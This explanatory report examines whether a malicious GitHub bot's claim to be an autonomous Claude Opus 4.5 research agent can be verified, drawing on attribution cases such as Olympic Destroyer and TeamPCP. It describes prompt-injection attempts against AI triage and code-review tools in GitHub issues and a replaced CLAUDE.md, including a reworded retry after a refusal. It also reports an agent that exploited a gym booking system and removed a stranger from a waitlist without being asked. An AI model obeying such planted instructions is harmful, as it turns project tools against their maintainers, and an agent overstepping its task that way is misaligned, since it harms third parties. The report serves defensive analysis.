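# Self-identification claims by malicious bots: can an attacker's stated AI model and purpose be verified?

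## What does a bot claim when it names its AI model and its purpose?

In February 2026 hackerbot-claw, an account on the code-sharing website GitHub, described itself on its profile as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". Varun Sharma (2026) reported in *hackerbot-claw*, written for the security company StepSecurity, that the account spent about ten days attacking well-known open-source projects on GitHub. Claude Opus 4.5, made by the American company Anthropic, is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained to predict text and can write, reason and issue commands.

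Bots, programs that act over a network without a person controlling each step, have described themselves for decades. A search engine's crawler, for example, usually gives its name to every website it visits. People rarely check these descriptions, but when the bot is an attacker, they use them to decide whom to blame and which company to call. A bot's declared identity is what it states about its own model, maker or purpose, in any channel. Attribution is the inference from evidence to who or what carried out an attack. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note in *Say Shibboleth* that attribution has long focused on who is behind an intrusion, and that LLM-driven attacks now make the attacking software a further thing to identify.

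Writers can easily start reporting a bot's claimed identity as fact. Datadog, a software company, was one of hackerbot-claw's targets. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper wrote under a screenshot of the profile that the attacker "claimed to be" an AI agent running on Opus 4.5. Elsewhere in the article, they call it an AI agent outright.

### Four claims in one sentence, and one left out

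The profile sentence contains four claims: an AI is acting, the AI is Claude Opus 4.5, it acts without a human, and its purpose is research. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

An AI is acting only if a model chooses the steps. Usually this is done by an agent, which is an LLM connected to tools so that it can act over many steps with little or no human input. But an ordinary script can also try a fixed list of break-in techniques on hundreds of projects overnight, and a person can type the commands and sign them with a robot emoji. Speed and volume alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

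A model reaches its target only through a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and instructions and runs its commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source assistant OpenClaw are both harnesses. Pasquini and colleagues treat the model and the harness as separate things to identify, but the profile sentence names only the model. Someone can change the model in the harness's settings without updating the profile, so a label that was accurate when it was written can become outdated.

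"Autonomous" is the vaguest word in the sentence. It might mean that nobody approved the individual steps, nobody picked the targets, or nobody was watching at all. The bot still had an operator, the person or group that starts an agent and gives it its goal. Varun Sharma calls hackerbot-claw an autonomous bot, while Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, an investigator's report from the same week, says only that it was "autonomous or semi-autonomous".

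What an agent does can differ from its operator's purpose. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Adamya Sharma, August 2026) describes an Australian who asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book him a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes months further ahead than the system was meant to allow, and removed another person from a waitlist, which the user had never requested. "Booking a gym class" would have been an honest statement of purpose, but it would not have revealed that someone else would lose their place. An operator who wants to steal passwords can also tell an agent that the work is authorised research, and the agent may then repeat that description wherever it introduces itself.

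A hobbyist with a simple script could be honest about doing research but wrong about everything else, while a thief could run exactly the named model, unattended, and lie only about the purpose. The hackerbot-claw profile also asked for cryptocurrency donations, which either of them might do.

The bot's statement does not identify its operator, which would matter most to a court because prosecutors can charge a person but not a model. Investigators disagree about whether the same attacker was behind an earlier throwaway account. *MegaGame10418*, by the security company BoostSecurity, links the bot to that account, partly because a maintainer of one target project judged from audit logs that the same attacker was probably behind both. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a tracker run by the security researcher Rami McCarthy, treats the two as different actors and quotes that project's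 own post-mortem in support. Resolving this disagreement would not show which model the bot was running.

### Where a bot describes itself, and who writes the description

A bot on GitHub, or on the wider internet, has several places in which to describe itself.

| Place | What it holds | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Account profile | Name, picture and a short free text | Whoever can log in to the account |
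| README | A longer text on the front page of a code repository | Anyone with permission to change the repository |
| Commit | A saved change to code, with a message and an author's name | Whoever makes the commit |
| User agent string | A short text in a web request, naming the program that sent it | The sending program, and the operator who can reconfigure it |
| Protocol handshake | Details that two programs exchange as they connect | Each side, for its own details |

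The attacker's side supplies the text in every row. GitHub adds a few facts, such as an account's creation date (20 February 2026 for hackerbot-claw), but does not vouch for the free text beside them.

Detail can make a claim look proven when it isn't. According to Varun Sharma, hackerbot-claw's README described an index of software weaknesses with 9 classes and 47 sub-patterns, plus a log of recent sessions. The description may be accurate, but whoever wrote the bot's profile could also have written the README, so agreement between the two adds very little evidence for the bot's claims.

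The author's name on a commit looks more official but is hardly safer to trust. Git, the version-control system GitHub uses, records whatever name the committer's machine supplies. David Lindin's blog post *When the Security Scanner Becomes the Weapon* (2026) describes a March 2026 attack on the tools around Trivy, a popular security scanner, in which the intruders put real maintainers' identities on malicious commits and copied genuine commit messages. A project can reduce this risk by requiring a cryptographic signature on each commit, as Datadog does for both people and bots.

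Software usually fills in user agent strings and handshakes by default, so an operator who never thought about them may leave an honest label in place. An unremarkable default is therefore somewhat more informative than a sentence written for an audience, though the operator can change either. Pasquini and colleagues list the user agent among the free parameters that an attacker fills in when requesting a page.

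The most important handshake for agents is that of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In its specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the connecting program, called the client, sends its name and version, and the example adds a title and a description. These fields identify the client software, so Pasquini and colleagues had to add a field to a decoy server to ask agents for their model as well. Hefner and Roth have since proposed making the protocol stateless, so that each request can stand alone. This would remove the opening handshake and send the same details with every request, but the client would still write them.

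It is often unclear who wrote a bot's stated identity. The operator may have typed the profile text before starting the agent, even if it reads as the agent describing itself. The agent may also have written the text, either on instruction or without any instruction about how to identify itself.

### Four observers who could check

The target is usually the first to see evidence of an attack. It can see the requests that reached its systems and the commands that ran there, but not the attacker's machine, the conversation between operator and model, or the tool calls inside the harness. Pasquini and colleagues call this position "blind and passive". A target can try fingerprinting, which means identifying a model or harness from patterns in what it writes or does. It can also set up a honeypot, a decoy system built to attract attackers and record what they do. Some honeypots use prompt injection,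 placing text where the visiting agent will read it to make the agent follow the honeypot owner's instructions. Much of the accuracy that researchers report for fingerprinting comes from closed-set tests, in which the true answer is always one of the candidates the classifier knows. Real attackers may use a model that isn't among those candidates, and open-set methods allow for this.

GitHub, the hosting platform, can see an account's activity across all its targets. After hackerbot-claw's account had disappeared, Hamsen and colleagues could still retrieve its public activity log from GitHub, which listed 16 pull requests (proposed code changes), two issues and eight comments in nine repositories. GitHub itself can also see where an account's logins come from, which helps to find an operator and link accounts. None of this identifies the model that wrote the text.

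A model's provider, the company that runs it and sells access to it, may have records of its use. If Claude wrote the commands that Datadog found in its logs, then Anthropic, or a company that resells access to Claude, probably handled the session. A match between those records and the target's logs would be strong evidence for the model claim. A failed search would be weaker evidence against it, because the traffic may have gone through an intermediary or the provider may have kept too few records. An open-weight model may have no provider to ask, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer seeing its use.

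Investigators can learn the most by obtaining the operator's machine or the files on it. Session logs there can show the model, the harness, the operator's instructions and when a person stepped in. Pasquini and colleagues report that in one campaign Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, identified the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent from logs and configuration files that the attacker had exposed by mistake. Investigators cannot count on such mistakes, and an operator who expects a search can alter files beforehand.

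### How much an unchecked statement is worth

Most of the time none of this evidence is at hand when the news breaks, and all that anyone has is the statement. It still counts for something. Probability theory gives the amount through Bayes' rule, in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement | true) / P(statement | false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before reading the bot's statement, and the posterior odds are the odds after reading it. P(statement | true) is the probability that a bot would make the statement if the claim were true, and P(statement | false) is the probability that it would make the statement if the claim were false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and the statement affects the odds only through this ratio.

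The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that, before reading the profile, an analyst gives a 30% chance that an attacking bot runs Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose also that half of the bots that run the model say so, and that a quarter of the bots that don't run it make the same claim. Of 1,000 such bots, 300 run the model and 150 of them say so, while 700 do not and 175 of them say so anyway. That makes 150 of the 325 claims true, or about 46%. The claim therefore raises the analyst's estimate from 30% to about 46%, but it is still more likely false than true.

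The result depends mostly on how often impostors make the claim. If they make it as often as honest bots do, the ratio is 1 and the analyst's estimate stays at 30%. If only one impostor in twenty makes it, the ratio is 10 and the estimate rises to about 81%. This frequency is the hardest number to estimate because nobody has a count of lying bots, and it will change with fashion. An operator may name a famous model to attract attention or to embarrass the model's maker.

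If the same model name appears in the profile, the README and a commit message, the ratio of 2 should not be applied three times, which would raise 30% to about 77%. Doing so is valid only if the three statements are independent given the truth. These are not, because they have the same author, and a bot that lies in its profile will presumably lie in its README.

Each part of the profile sentence also needs its own prior and its own calculation. The whole sentence can be no more probable than its least probable part, so in the example, the chance that hackerbot-claw's full description is accurate could not exceed 46%, however good the evidence that an AI was acting.

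### A forged label in 2018

Attackers planted false labels long before any of them claimed to be an AI. On 9 February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. The Games' website reportedly went down, and spectators could not print their tickets.

Analysts soon found resemblances to the work of several groups, which Talos, Cisco's security research group, reviewed. A file name and a file-wiping routine resembled malware from the Lazarus group, which the United States links to North Korea. Other code matched a password-stealing tool that a group known as APT3 had used, but that tool derives from Mimikatz, which anyone can download. One function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in the work of a third group, APT10. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory, that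 the attackers had deliberately included some of it, and that software evidence alone could not settle who was responsible.

The most persuasive clue was also a kind of self-description, the Rich header, which Microsoft's build tools write into most Windows programs to list the tools and versions that produced the file. Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one in a sample from Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus. In terms of the odds formula, an exact match seemed like it would almost never occur unless Lazarus had built the program. But copies of the Bluenoroff file were in circulation, and a forger could copy the header from one of them.

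Securelist's researchers exposed the forgery by comparing the header with the rest of the file. The header listed components from Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming package, but the program contained startup code that only the 2010 version produces. The researchers also found another copy of the wiper, apparently compiled soon after the attack on the hotels in Pyeongchang, with a header that looked genuine. They think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake that header.

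In October 2020, a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. These are charges, not convictions. A US official quoted by SecureWorld said the conspirators had tried to pin Olympic Destroyer on North Korea. Their forgery took technical skill and knowledge of what analysts look for, while putting a false model name on a GitHub profile only takes typing one line.

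### People who pose as agents

Even the basic claim that an AI is acting can be false. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, admitted only AI agents as members, and most of them ran on OpenClaw. *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026), published by the security company Tenable, describes how one of its researchers joined in disguise that February. The researcher used Claude Code to build a small program for posting, commenting and voting, and registered several accounts. Nobody seemed to notice that a person was behind them. One early post drew three replies, all spam, but some apparently genuine agents later agreed to be interviewed and described their owners. The researcher concluded that there is "no easy way to tell" how many accounts are agents, people in disguise or spam bots.

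*Hacking Moltbook*, by Wiz, a cloud security company that found the site's database open to anyone, reported that Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 each. The database also exposed the agents' access tokens, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* likens to proof of identity. Anyone who held a token could post as somebody else's agent.

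On that site, an account's claim to be an AI carried no information about whether it was one. The site was open only to agents, so every account presented itself as one. Agents and impostors therefore made the claim equally often, and the likelihood ratio in the odds formula was 1.

Evidence from outside the bot's own statement was more informative. OpenClaw agents wake on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for irregular posting as a sign that people were prompting them in between. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so a lower score means more regular posting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li reads as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li reads as human-influenced. After a 44-hour shutdown forced every agent's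 owner to log it in again, the irregular accounts came back first, which supports this reading because one would expect accounts tended by people to return sooner.

Timing is only an indirect sign of autonomy. A plain script on a timer would pass as an autonomous agent, and an unattended agent without a fixed schedule would look human-influenced. Regular posting also doesn't mean that no person shaped the posts, since an account could run unattended and still follow its operator's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026), another study of the site, points out that people write the configuration files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that an operator can use those files to order spam or manipulation.

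## What did hackerbot-claw say about itself, and what could investigators confirm?

Preparations for hackerbot-claw began almost four weeks before its first known attack. Eilon Cohen, who investigated the campaign for the security company Pillar Security, found that someone registered an early version of its web domain on 31 January 2026, through a service that hides the buyer's name. The GitHub account's owner created it on 20 February, then set up the profile page and tested the automation behind it over the next two days.

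The profile named the model as Claude Opus 4.5 and gave its setting as "extended thinking", in which Claude reasons at length before it answers. According to the README, the agent used its index of weaknesses to scan projects by itself, checked each find and left a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the weakness is real. When Varun Sharma read the session log for StepSecurity around 1 March, it listed five successful sessions from the previous two days.

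A scheduled job kept that log up to date by copying text from a private GitHub note to the public profile. Cohen found the same style of session identifier in the log and on the account's attacks, so both almost certainly came from one operation. But only the owner could edit the private note. Investigators could check claimed successes against the targets' own build records, and several of the claims match, but they had nothing to check the described method against.

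The profile listed a Bitcoin address and an Ethereum address under the heading "Keep Me Running". The heading suggests that the bot pays for its own upkeep, but any money would go to whoever held the wallets' keys. Neither address had received a payment when Cohen checked.

### The attacks

Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, which the maintainers accept or refuse. An automated build workflow is a list of steps that a computer runs when something happens in the project, such as a new pull request that needs testing. Several well-known projects had made the mistake of letting their workflows run code or text from strangers with the project's own permissions. Some of these workflows also held access tokens, which work like passwords for programs.

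BoostSecurity dates the account's first attack to 05:12 UTC on 27 February. Microsoft and Datadog were the first targets. Trivy and ambient-code/platform followed early the next morning, and two more projects that evening. The account attacked its last known target on 2 March, a day after StepSecurity published its findings. The outcomes below combine the investigators' reports with Datadog's own account.

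| Project | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The attacker's command probably ran, because a step that should take milliseconds took 2 minutes 38 seconds |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | The command ran, and the attacker pushed a harmless commit to a side branch |
| Datadog's datadog-agent | Two issues contained instructions for an AI tool that sorts incoming reports, and the tool refused them |
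| Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner | Code ran, and someone used a stolen token to deface the front page; much worse damage came from a disputed source |
| ambient-code/platform | An AI code reviewer refused two sets of planted instructions |
| awesome-go, a list of software for the Go language | Code ran and sent a token with write access to the attacker's server |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | Code ran |
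| RustPython, a version of the Python language | The attacker's command started, but an encoding error stopped it |

### Three investigations, three sets of numbers

StepSecurity, Datadog and Pillar Security all published detailed accounts, and they disagree on basic figures.

| | StepSecurity | Datadog | Pillar Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of attacks | 21 February | 27 February | 27 February |
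| Last day | 2 March | 2 March | 28 February |
| Repositories | At least 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Pull requests | 12 or more | 16 | 14 |
| Compromised | 4, 5 or 6 | Confirms its own | 3 confirmed, 2 possible |

By Cohen's timeline, the owner was still building the profile on StepSecurity's start date. None of the investigators describes an attack before 27 February. That date also has the best source, since Hamsen and colleagues took it from GitHub's activity log, which the attacker did not write. The attacks therefore lasted about four days, not the "ten days" given in early coverage, and most of the activity fell within the first 37 hours.

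The number of targets depends on what counts as a target. Cohen left out RustPython, which the account attacked the day before Pillar published, and did not count datadog-agent as a target in its own right. Sharma counted RustPython but not datadog-agent. BoostSecurity included both and reached eight. Datadog counted nine by including every repository where the account did anything.

Sharma's post puts the number of successful break-ins at "at least 4 out of 7" at the top, "at least 6" in a later list, and "5 out of 7" at the end. The post grew as new targets turned up, which may explain the lowest figure. Sharma treats three break-ins as certain (Trivy, awesome-go and Akri) and two as likely (Microsoft and Datadog), which makes five, or six counting RustPython's partial failure. Cohen accepted only the three certain ones. Datadog has since confirmed that the attacker's command ran in its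 pipeline, so the attacker succeeded in at least four projects. Microsoft had made no public statement when Cohen wrote.

Outside observers also got smaller details wrong. Sharma says Datadog had a fix within 9 hours, and Cohen says 12 hours and 37 minutes, but by Datadog's own timeline it took about 11 hours.

### Was a person steering?

Of the three investigations, only Cohen's examines at any length whether the bot was "autonomous." The case for automation rests mainly on timing, and Cohen writes that "no human types that fast." The account pushed its first changes to a fork, a personal copy of a target's code, 11 seconds after creating it. It opened four trial pull requests on awesome-go within half an hour and closed each one after about a minute (59 seconds, by Cohen's account). That evening, code from a pull request ran in awesome-go's workflow, and 11 minutes later a new pull request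 arrived that also stole the token.

The 11-second, 59-second and 11-minute intervals barely change the odds that an AI was acting, because they are about as likely with an ordinary script as with an LLM. Cohen explains the 11 seconds by saying the changes were ready in advance, and a short script can copy a project and push a prepared change to it. The 59-second cycles also fit a script with a timer. They may not have been probes, because Sharma reads the same four pull requests as attacks that failed on a technical error. A person could read a result, edit a few lines and try again in 11 minutes. Cohen treats this interval first as evidence of machine speed and later as one of the operator's "real-time strategic decisions".

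Cohen's evidence that a human was involved comes largely from the profile page's update job. GitHub's history lists 69 runs of that job and labels 10 of them "manual", spread over four working sessions. One manual run came 32 seconds after a commit, and developers often save a change and run it at once. Cohen concedes that an automated pipeline could also explain the timing. The first seven runs are missing, as if somebody had deleted early tests. The "manual" label doesn't prove that a person pressed the button, since a program can send the same request. Even if a person started all 10 runs, that person was maintaining a scoreboard and could have left the attacks to run unattended.

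Activity also clustered in two daily windows, 02:00 to 06:00 and 17:00 to 19:00 UTC. These would be evening and daytime hours for someone in the Americas, though Cohen has little confidence in the location. The pattern is weak because it rests on four sessions, and Datadog received its two malicious issues at about 07:28 and 07:42 UTC, outside both windows. The windows may well reflect when a person started the agent, but they don't establish whether that person also chose each step.

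Cohen's other sign of human judgement is that the targets were prominent projects with workflows a stranger could trigger by posting a comment. But a program that searched popular projects for that weakness would produce much the same list, and according to its README, the bot did this. The two issues in datadog-agent were attacks, though Cohen describes them as decoys meant for reconnaissance. Datadog found that both contained instructions aimed at its AI sorting tool, including one to relabel every open issue in the project.

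Another of Cohen's clues probably has an innocent explanation. The attacker's copy of Trivy appeared to come from a third-party mirror, which Cohen suggests may have been a way to avoid alerting the maintainers. But BoostSecurity explains that when Trivy's repository later became private, GitHub automatically made that mirror the parent of the remaining copies. Anyone who looked afterwards would have seen the mirror as the source, whichever repository the attacker had actually copied.

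Two more clues concern the operator's reactions. About half an hour after the theft of a token from Trivy, someone slowed the profile's updates from every 30 minutes to every five hours. Cohen reads this as an attempt to attract less notice, even though the account kept signing its attacks with a robot and a lobster emoji. At ambient-code, 12 minutes after the AI reviewer refused the first set of planted instructions, a milder version arrived, reworded as a policy on consistency. Either a person or an LLM could have rewritten the text in that time.

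Cohen concludes that this was "a human operator using an LLM as an execution layer". In Cohen's account, a person chose the targets and techniques, the AI wrote the attack code and opened the pull requests, and the autonomous persona was "partly functional, partly cover story". The same article also says the agent very likely worked autonomously. The two statements are consistent if "autonomously" refers only to the individual steps.

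Cohen is probably right that a human was involved, if only because someone had to register domains and build the profile. The best evidence that an LLM was also involved is one of the datadog-agent issues, in which the attacker told the sorting tool to ignore specific rules that Datadog had given it. Whoever or whatever wrote the issue had read those rules, presumably in the project's public files. Each of the other attacks was also fitted to a particular project's weakness, which a fixed script could not have done but a skilled person could have, with or without a chatbot's help. In the second issue, the attacker tried to add the bot as an owner of Datadog's code under a name that GitHub does not accept as a user, a mistake that either an LLM or a careless person could have made. Cohen's division of labour is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would take evidence from the operator's side,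 and none has been published.

### The claim to be Claude Opus 4.5

The only published evidence that the bot ran on Opus 4.5 is the account's own text. Cohen lists it under "Claimed model", and the StepSecurity and Datadog articles also report it as the attacker's claim. None of the three includes a captured exchange with Anthropic's service, a file from the attacker's machine or a comparison between the bot's writing and Claude's. BoostSecurity's article states that the attacker used the OpenClaw harness but gives no evidence for this, and the claim may be based on the account's name.

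The attacker clearly knew Anthropic's products. The account replaced a project's CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code loads when it starts work, and posted a comment asking Claude for a review. But the target used Claude Code, and anyone can read that product's documentation, so these actions don't show which model the attacker used.

None of these articles reports a comment from GitHub or from Anthropic, whose records might settle the question. Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* reports that GitHub deleted the account. GitHub presumably did so because of what the account had done, and would have done the same whatever model the bot ran, if any.

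There is much better evidence for the identity of the defending AI. Sharma identifies ambient-code's reviewer as Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code. The project's maintainers had set up the workflow, and GitHub's servers ran it and kept a summary of the job, including every file the reviewer opened and its reasoning up to the point where it recognised the attack. The attacker could not edit these records, and the maintainers could check them against their Anthropic account. An outsider can therefore be fairly sure which model refused the attack, but the only evidence for the model that supposedly launched it is a line on a profile page.

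### How the claim became a fact

The first report already stated part of the bot's self-description as fact. Sharma wrote that the account "describes itself as" an autonomous agent powered by Claude, but the post's headline called it an AI-powered bot, and the introduction said this "wasn't a human attacker working weekends". Robert attributed the self-description to the bot and doubted another of its claims because only the bot had made it. Yet Robert's article ends by stating that no human carried out the attack and that the attacker was an autonomous AI bot, and it cites StepSecurity on the dangers of automation.

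Later summaries repeated the conclusion that hackerbot-claw was autonomous without giving its source. The security company ARMO called it an autonomous AI agent and added that this "wasn't a human with a keyboard". By then Cohen had published evidence that a person was controlling it. After the second attack on Trivy in March, StepSecurity wrote that "an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw" had stolen the project's token.

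When these articles mention Opus 4.5, they mostly put it in quotation marks or mark it as a claim, perhaps because a product name obviously needs a source. But the writers repeated "autonomous" and "AI", which read like ordinary description, as if somebody had checked them.

### Who broke into Trivy?

Trivy suffered the worst damage. Someone deleted years of its releases, made the repository private, replaced it with an empty one, and published a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. Nearly all the early coverage blamed hackerbot-claw, but McCarthy's tracker, ramimac, lists "hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy" among false claims and identifies MegaGame10418, the earlier throwaway account, as the thief.

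The timing supports McCarthy's account of the first theft. MegaGame10418 opened a pull request on Trivy at 00:18 UTC on 27 February and pushed code that read secrets from the build machine's memory. BoostSecurity traced the online mailbox the code reported to, which received its last delivery at 00:27. According to the maintainers' audit logs, as Robert relays them, someone began using the stolen token at 12:01 that day, and the first malicious version of the VS Code extension also dates from 27 February. hackerbot-claw did not open its pull request on Trivy until 03:17 on 28 February, more than 15 hours after the stolen token was first used. Cohen places the whole sequence, including the deletions and the extension, within 45 minutes on 28 February, but the maintainers' logs date the mass deletion to 00:14 on 1 March.

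hackerbot-claw did get into Trivy, however. Its code ran in the project's workflow, and 19 minutes later someone used a stolen token to deface the front page in the bot's name. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, adds that Trivy's own service account, aqua-bot, created branches with the same robot-and-lobster name that hackerbot-claw used elsewhere. Whoever ran the bot therefore almost certainly held a working token. McCarthy's verdict is right about the original theft but too strong if "compromised" means any successful break-in.

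It is harder to settle whether one person ran both accounts. Trivy's lead maintainer first thought so, citing the country code, the user agent and the token's hash (a fingerprint calculated from the token) in the audit logs. The hash is poor evidence, because two attackers who stole from the same workflow would get the same token. The user agent later became evidence against this view, because Aqua reported in its post-mortem, which McCarthy quotes, that hackerbot-claw's user agent and behaviour differed from those in the other events its staff examined.

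The post-mortem came later and presumably drew on a fuller review, so it deserves more weight, though Aqua has not published the underlying logs. The two accounts also behaved differently. MegaGame10418 hid its program's output and closed its pull request within about a minute, while hackerbot-claw advertised itself. But both inserted their code in the same build file about 27 hours apart, which could mean that they shared an operator or that one attacker had seen the other's public pull request. Two separate attackers seem somewhat more likely.

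Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) does not settle the matter, because it attributes the February theft to unnamed "attackers" and mentions neither account. The opening of Aqua's first notice, reproduced in TechFeed's *Trivy security incident 2026-03-01* (2026), may have encouraged the confusion by grouping Trivy with "other popular projects" attacked the same day. The discussion thread under that notice contained the maintainers' timeline and their early view that one attacker was behind both accounts. Proulx reports that the intruders used aqua-bot to delete the thread on 19 March, so later readers depend on the passages that others had copied.

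The defacement also claimed that the bot had revoked the stolen token and left Trivy safe. Adnan Khan, a researcher who specialises in the security of GitHub's build workflows, found that automated jobs using that token began to fail at about 06:08 on 28 February, a little over two hours after the defacement, and recovered the next evening. Proulx had first written that Aqua never replaced the token, but corrected the article after Khan's finding. The failures are consistent with Aqua replacing the token, but they would also have occurred if the bot had revoked it. However, the maintainers believed that the person who deleted the releases on 1 March had used the stolen token, which would have been impossible if it no longer worked. Either they were mistaken about which credential that person used, or the bot's claim was false.

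### TeamPCP, and what a key can prove

On 19 March intruders used aqua-bot to publish a poisoned version of Trivy, which stole passwords from the machines it ran on. Aqua traces their access to February. The company had replaced its credentials after the first attack but missed some, so an intruder could have kept access. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that the replacement took several days, and that an intruder could have used a token that still worked to read the new credentials as they appeared.

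The malware contained a comment that read "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group that had previously stolen credentials and mined cryptocurrency on badly secured cloud servers. For about the first day, this label was most of the evidence against the group, and ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) called it a "self-attribution string". Aqua warned that the label could be a false flag and looked for other evidence in the malware's resemblance to the group's earlier tools and its targeting of cryptocurrency wallets.

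According to McCarthy, TeamPCP had already used the name of Shai-Hulud, an earlier piece of malware, for its own campaigns, and many readers then wrongly credited the group with the original. TeamPCP's code also mixes Russian, Iranian and Israeli references, apparently to confuse anyone trying to work out the group's nationality.

A reused encryption key is stronger evidence. The malware locked the stolen data using RSA, which lets anyone lock data with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key unlock it. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a retrospective by a site that tracks malicious code, reports that the same public key appeared in poisoned versions of two Python packages, LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx on 27 March. It calls this the strongest link between the stages of the campaign.

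The public key is in the malware, so anyone can copy it as easily as the name. But only TeamPCP could open files encrypted with it, so an ordinary imitator would replace it with a new key. The same key is therefore very unlikely to appear in two unrelated thefts, and the likelihood ratio for a match is large. A forger who wanted to shift the blame and didn't need the data, as with Olympic Destroyer, could still copy the key. Members or partners of the group may also share the private key, so a match identifies whoever can read the stolen files, and that may be several people.

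The key comparison covers LiteLLM and Telnyx, while other evidence supports the link to Trivy. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran the poisoned Trivy, which stole the token the attackers used to publish their version of LiteLLM. Both pieces of malware also packed the stolen data under the same file name.

Trend Micro had already linked the attacks through shared servers and tools when attackers hit KICS, another security scanner, on 22 April. An account tied to TeamPCP then boasted about the attack online. Trend Micro treats the boast as consistent with its earlier conclusion and gives its attribution medium to high confidence.

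None of this evidence extends to hackerbot-claw. The February script that BoostSecurity recovered from MegaGame10418 sent stolen secrets unencrypted, so it contains no key to compare. It reads secrets from memory the same way as the March malware, but its author credits a public tool for the technique. Pluto Security, which keeps a public history of TeamPCP's attacks, agrees with McCarthy that MegaGame10418 took Trivy's token in February. The token could have changed hands after that, since McCarthy describes TeamPCP as, among other things, a broker of stolen access. McCarthy lists two men from Perth as members of TeamPCP and records their arrest in August 2026. OpenSourceMalware considers it unconfirmed whether TeamPCP ever ran hackerbot-claw.

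## Can a bot be wrong about which model it runs on?

If hackerbot-claw did not run on Claude Opus 4.5, its operator may still have believed that it did. Operators don't see which model answers. They type a name into a settings file, the harness copies it into each request, and one or more companies pass the request along to a model. The name can become false at any of these steps. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible reasons why a service that resells access to many models might give a customer the wrong one. If the reseller misrepresents the model, the operator is the one deceived.

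### From the settings file to the reseller

The model name in a bot's settings file specifies which model to request. A misspelt name usually does little harm because the provider rejects the request. A valid name that someone else chose can stay in the file for months, for example when an operator copies another person's settings without reading that line.

The name can also stay the same while the model changes. Providers often let customers request a model by an alias, and the provider decides which version that alias refers to. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* that providers may update a model, its safety layers or its hidden instructions without announcing it. Some services also switch to a second model, called a fallback, when the first is unavailable. An operator who once agreed to a fallback may not know which model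 wrote a particular command.

The settings also hold the web address that receives the requests, and whoever runs that address decides which model answers. The address may belong to a reseller, also called a relay or router. In the usual arrangement, according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the reseller gives the customer a key, checks it on each request, forwards the request through one of its own accounts with a provider and passes the answer back. The reseller decrypts the traffic on the way, so the agent cannot tell a genuine answer from a substitute. A harness could read the model name returned with each answer, but the reseller controls that too (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, *What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026).

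Even careful users may not know which model they are using. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for research code that kept an official model's name but replaced the provider's address with that of a "shadow API", a reseller that also serves regions where the provider does not sell. They examined 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that called LLMs through an API and found that 21 used at least one shadow API. By searching for the addresses in other code, they identified 17 such services and 187 papers that used them. The researchers who wrote those papers could have named an official model in good faith without knowing which model had answered.

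Attackers have other reasons to buy through an intermediary, such as hiding who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a large trade in resold access to Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so proxy services resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts, replacing each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts and proxies to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and the report does not cover break-ins. But the 20,000-account network mixed those companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, who could include the operator of an attacking agent.

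An operator who got real Claude through such a proxy would be right to name Claude, though Anthropic's records would show the request under one of the proxy's accounts. Anthropic sees only the requests that reach it, so it cannot tell from them how often proxies send their customers' requests to some other model.

### Testing what a reseller delivers

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical problem. An auditor sends the same prompts many times to the official service and to the reseller, then tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Small differences are expected even if both sets come from the same model, because LLMs vary their answers.

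Suppose the auditor asks each service 50 times for a number from 1 to 10, and gets 7 from the official service 40 times but from the reseller 22 times. The auditor can shuffle all 100 answers, split them into two groups of 50 and count the 7s in each. Fewer than one in a thousand such splits would produce a gap of 18 or more, so the two services almost certainly answer differently. The same reasoning works for longer answers, but the auditor needs a measure of how similar two texts are.

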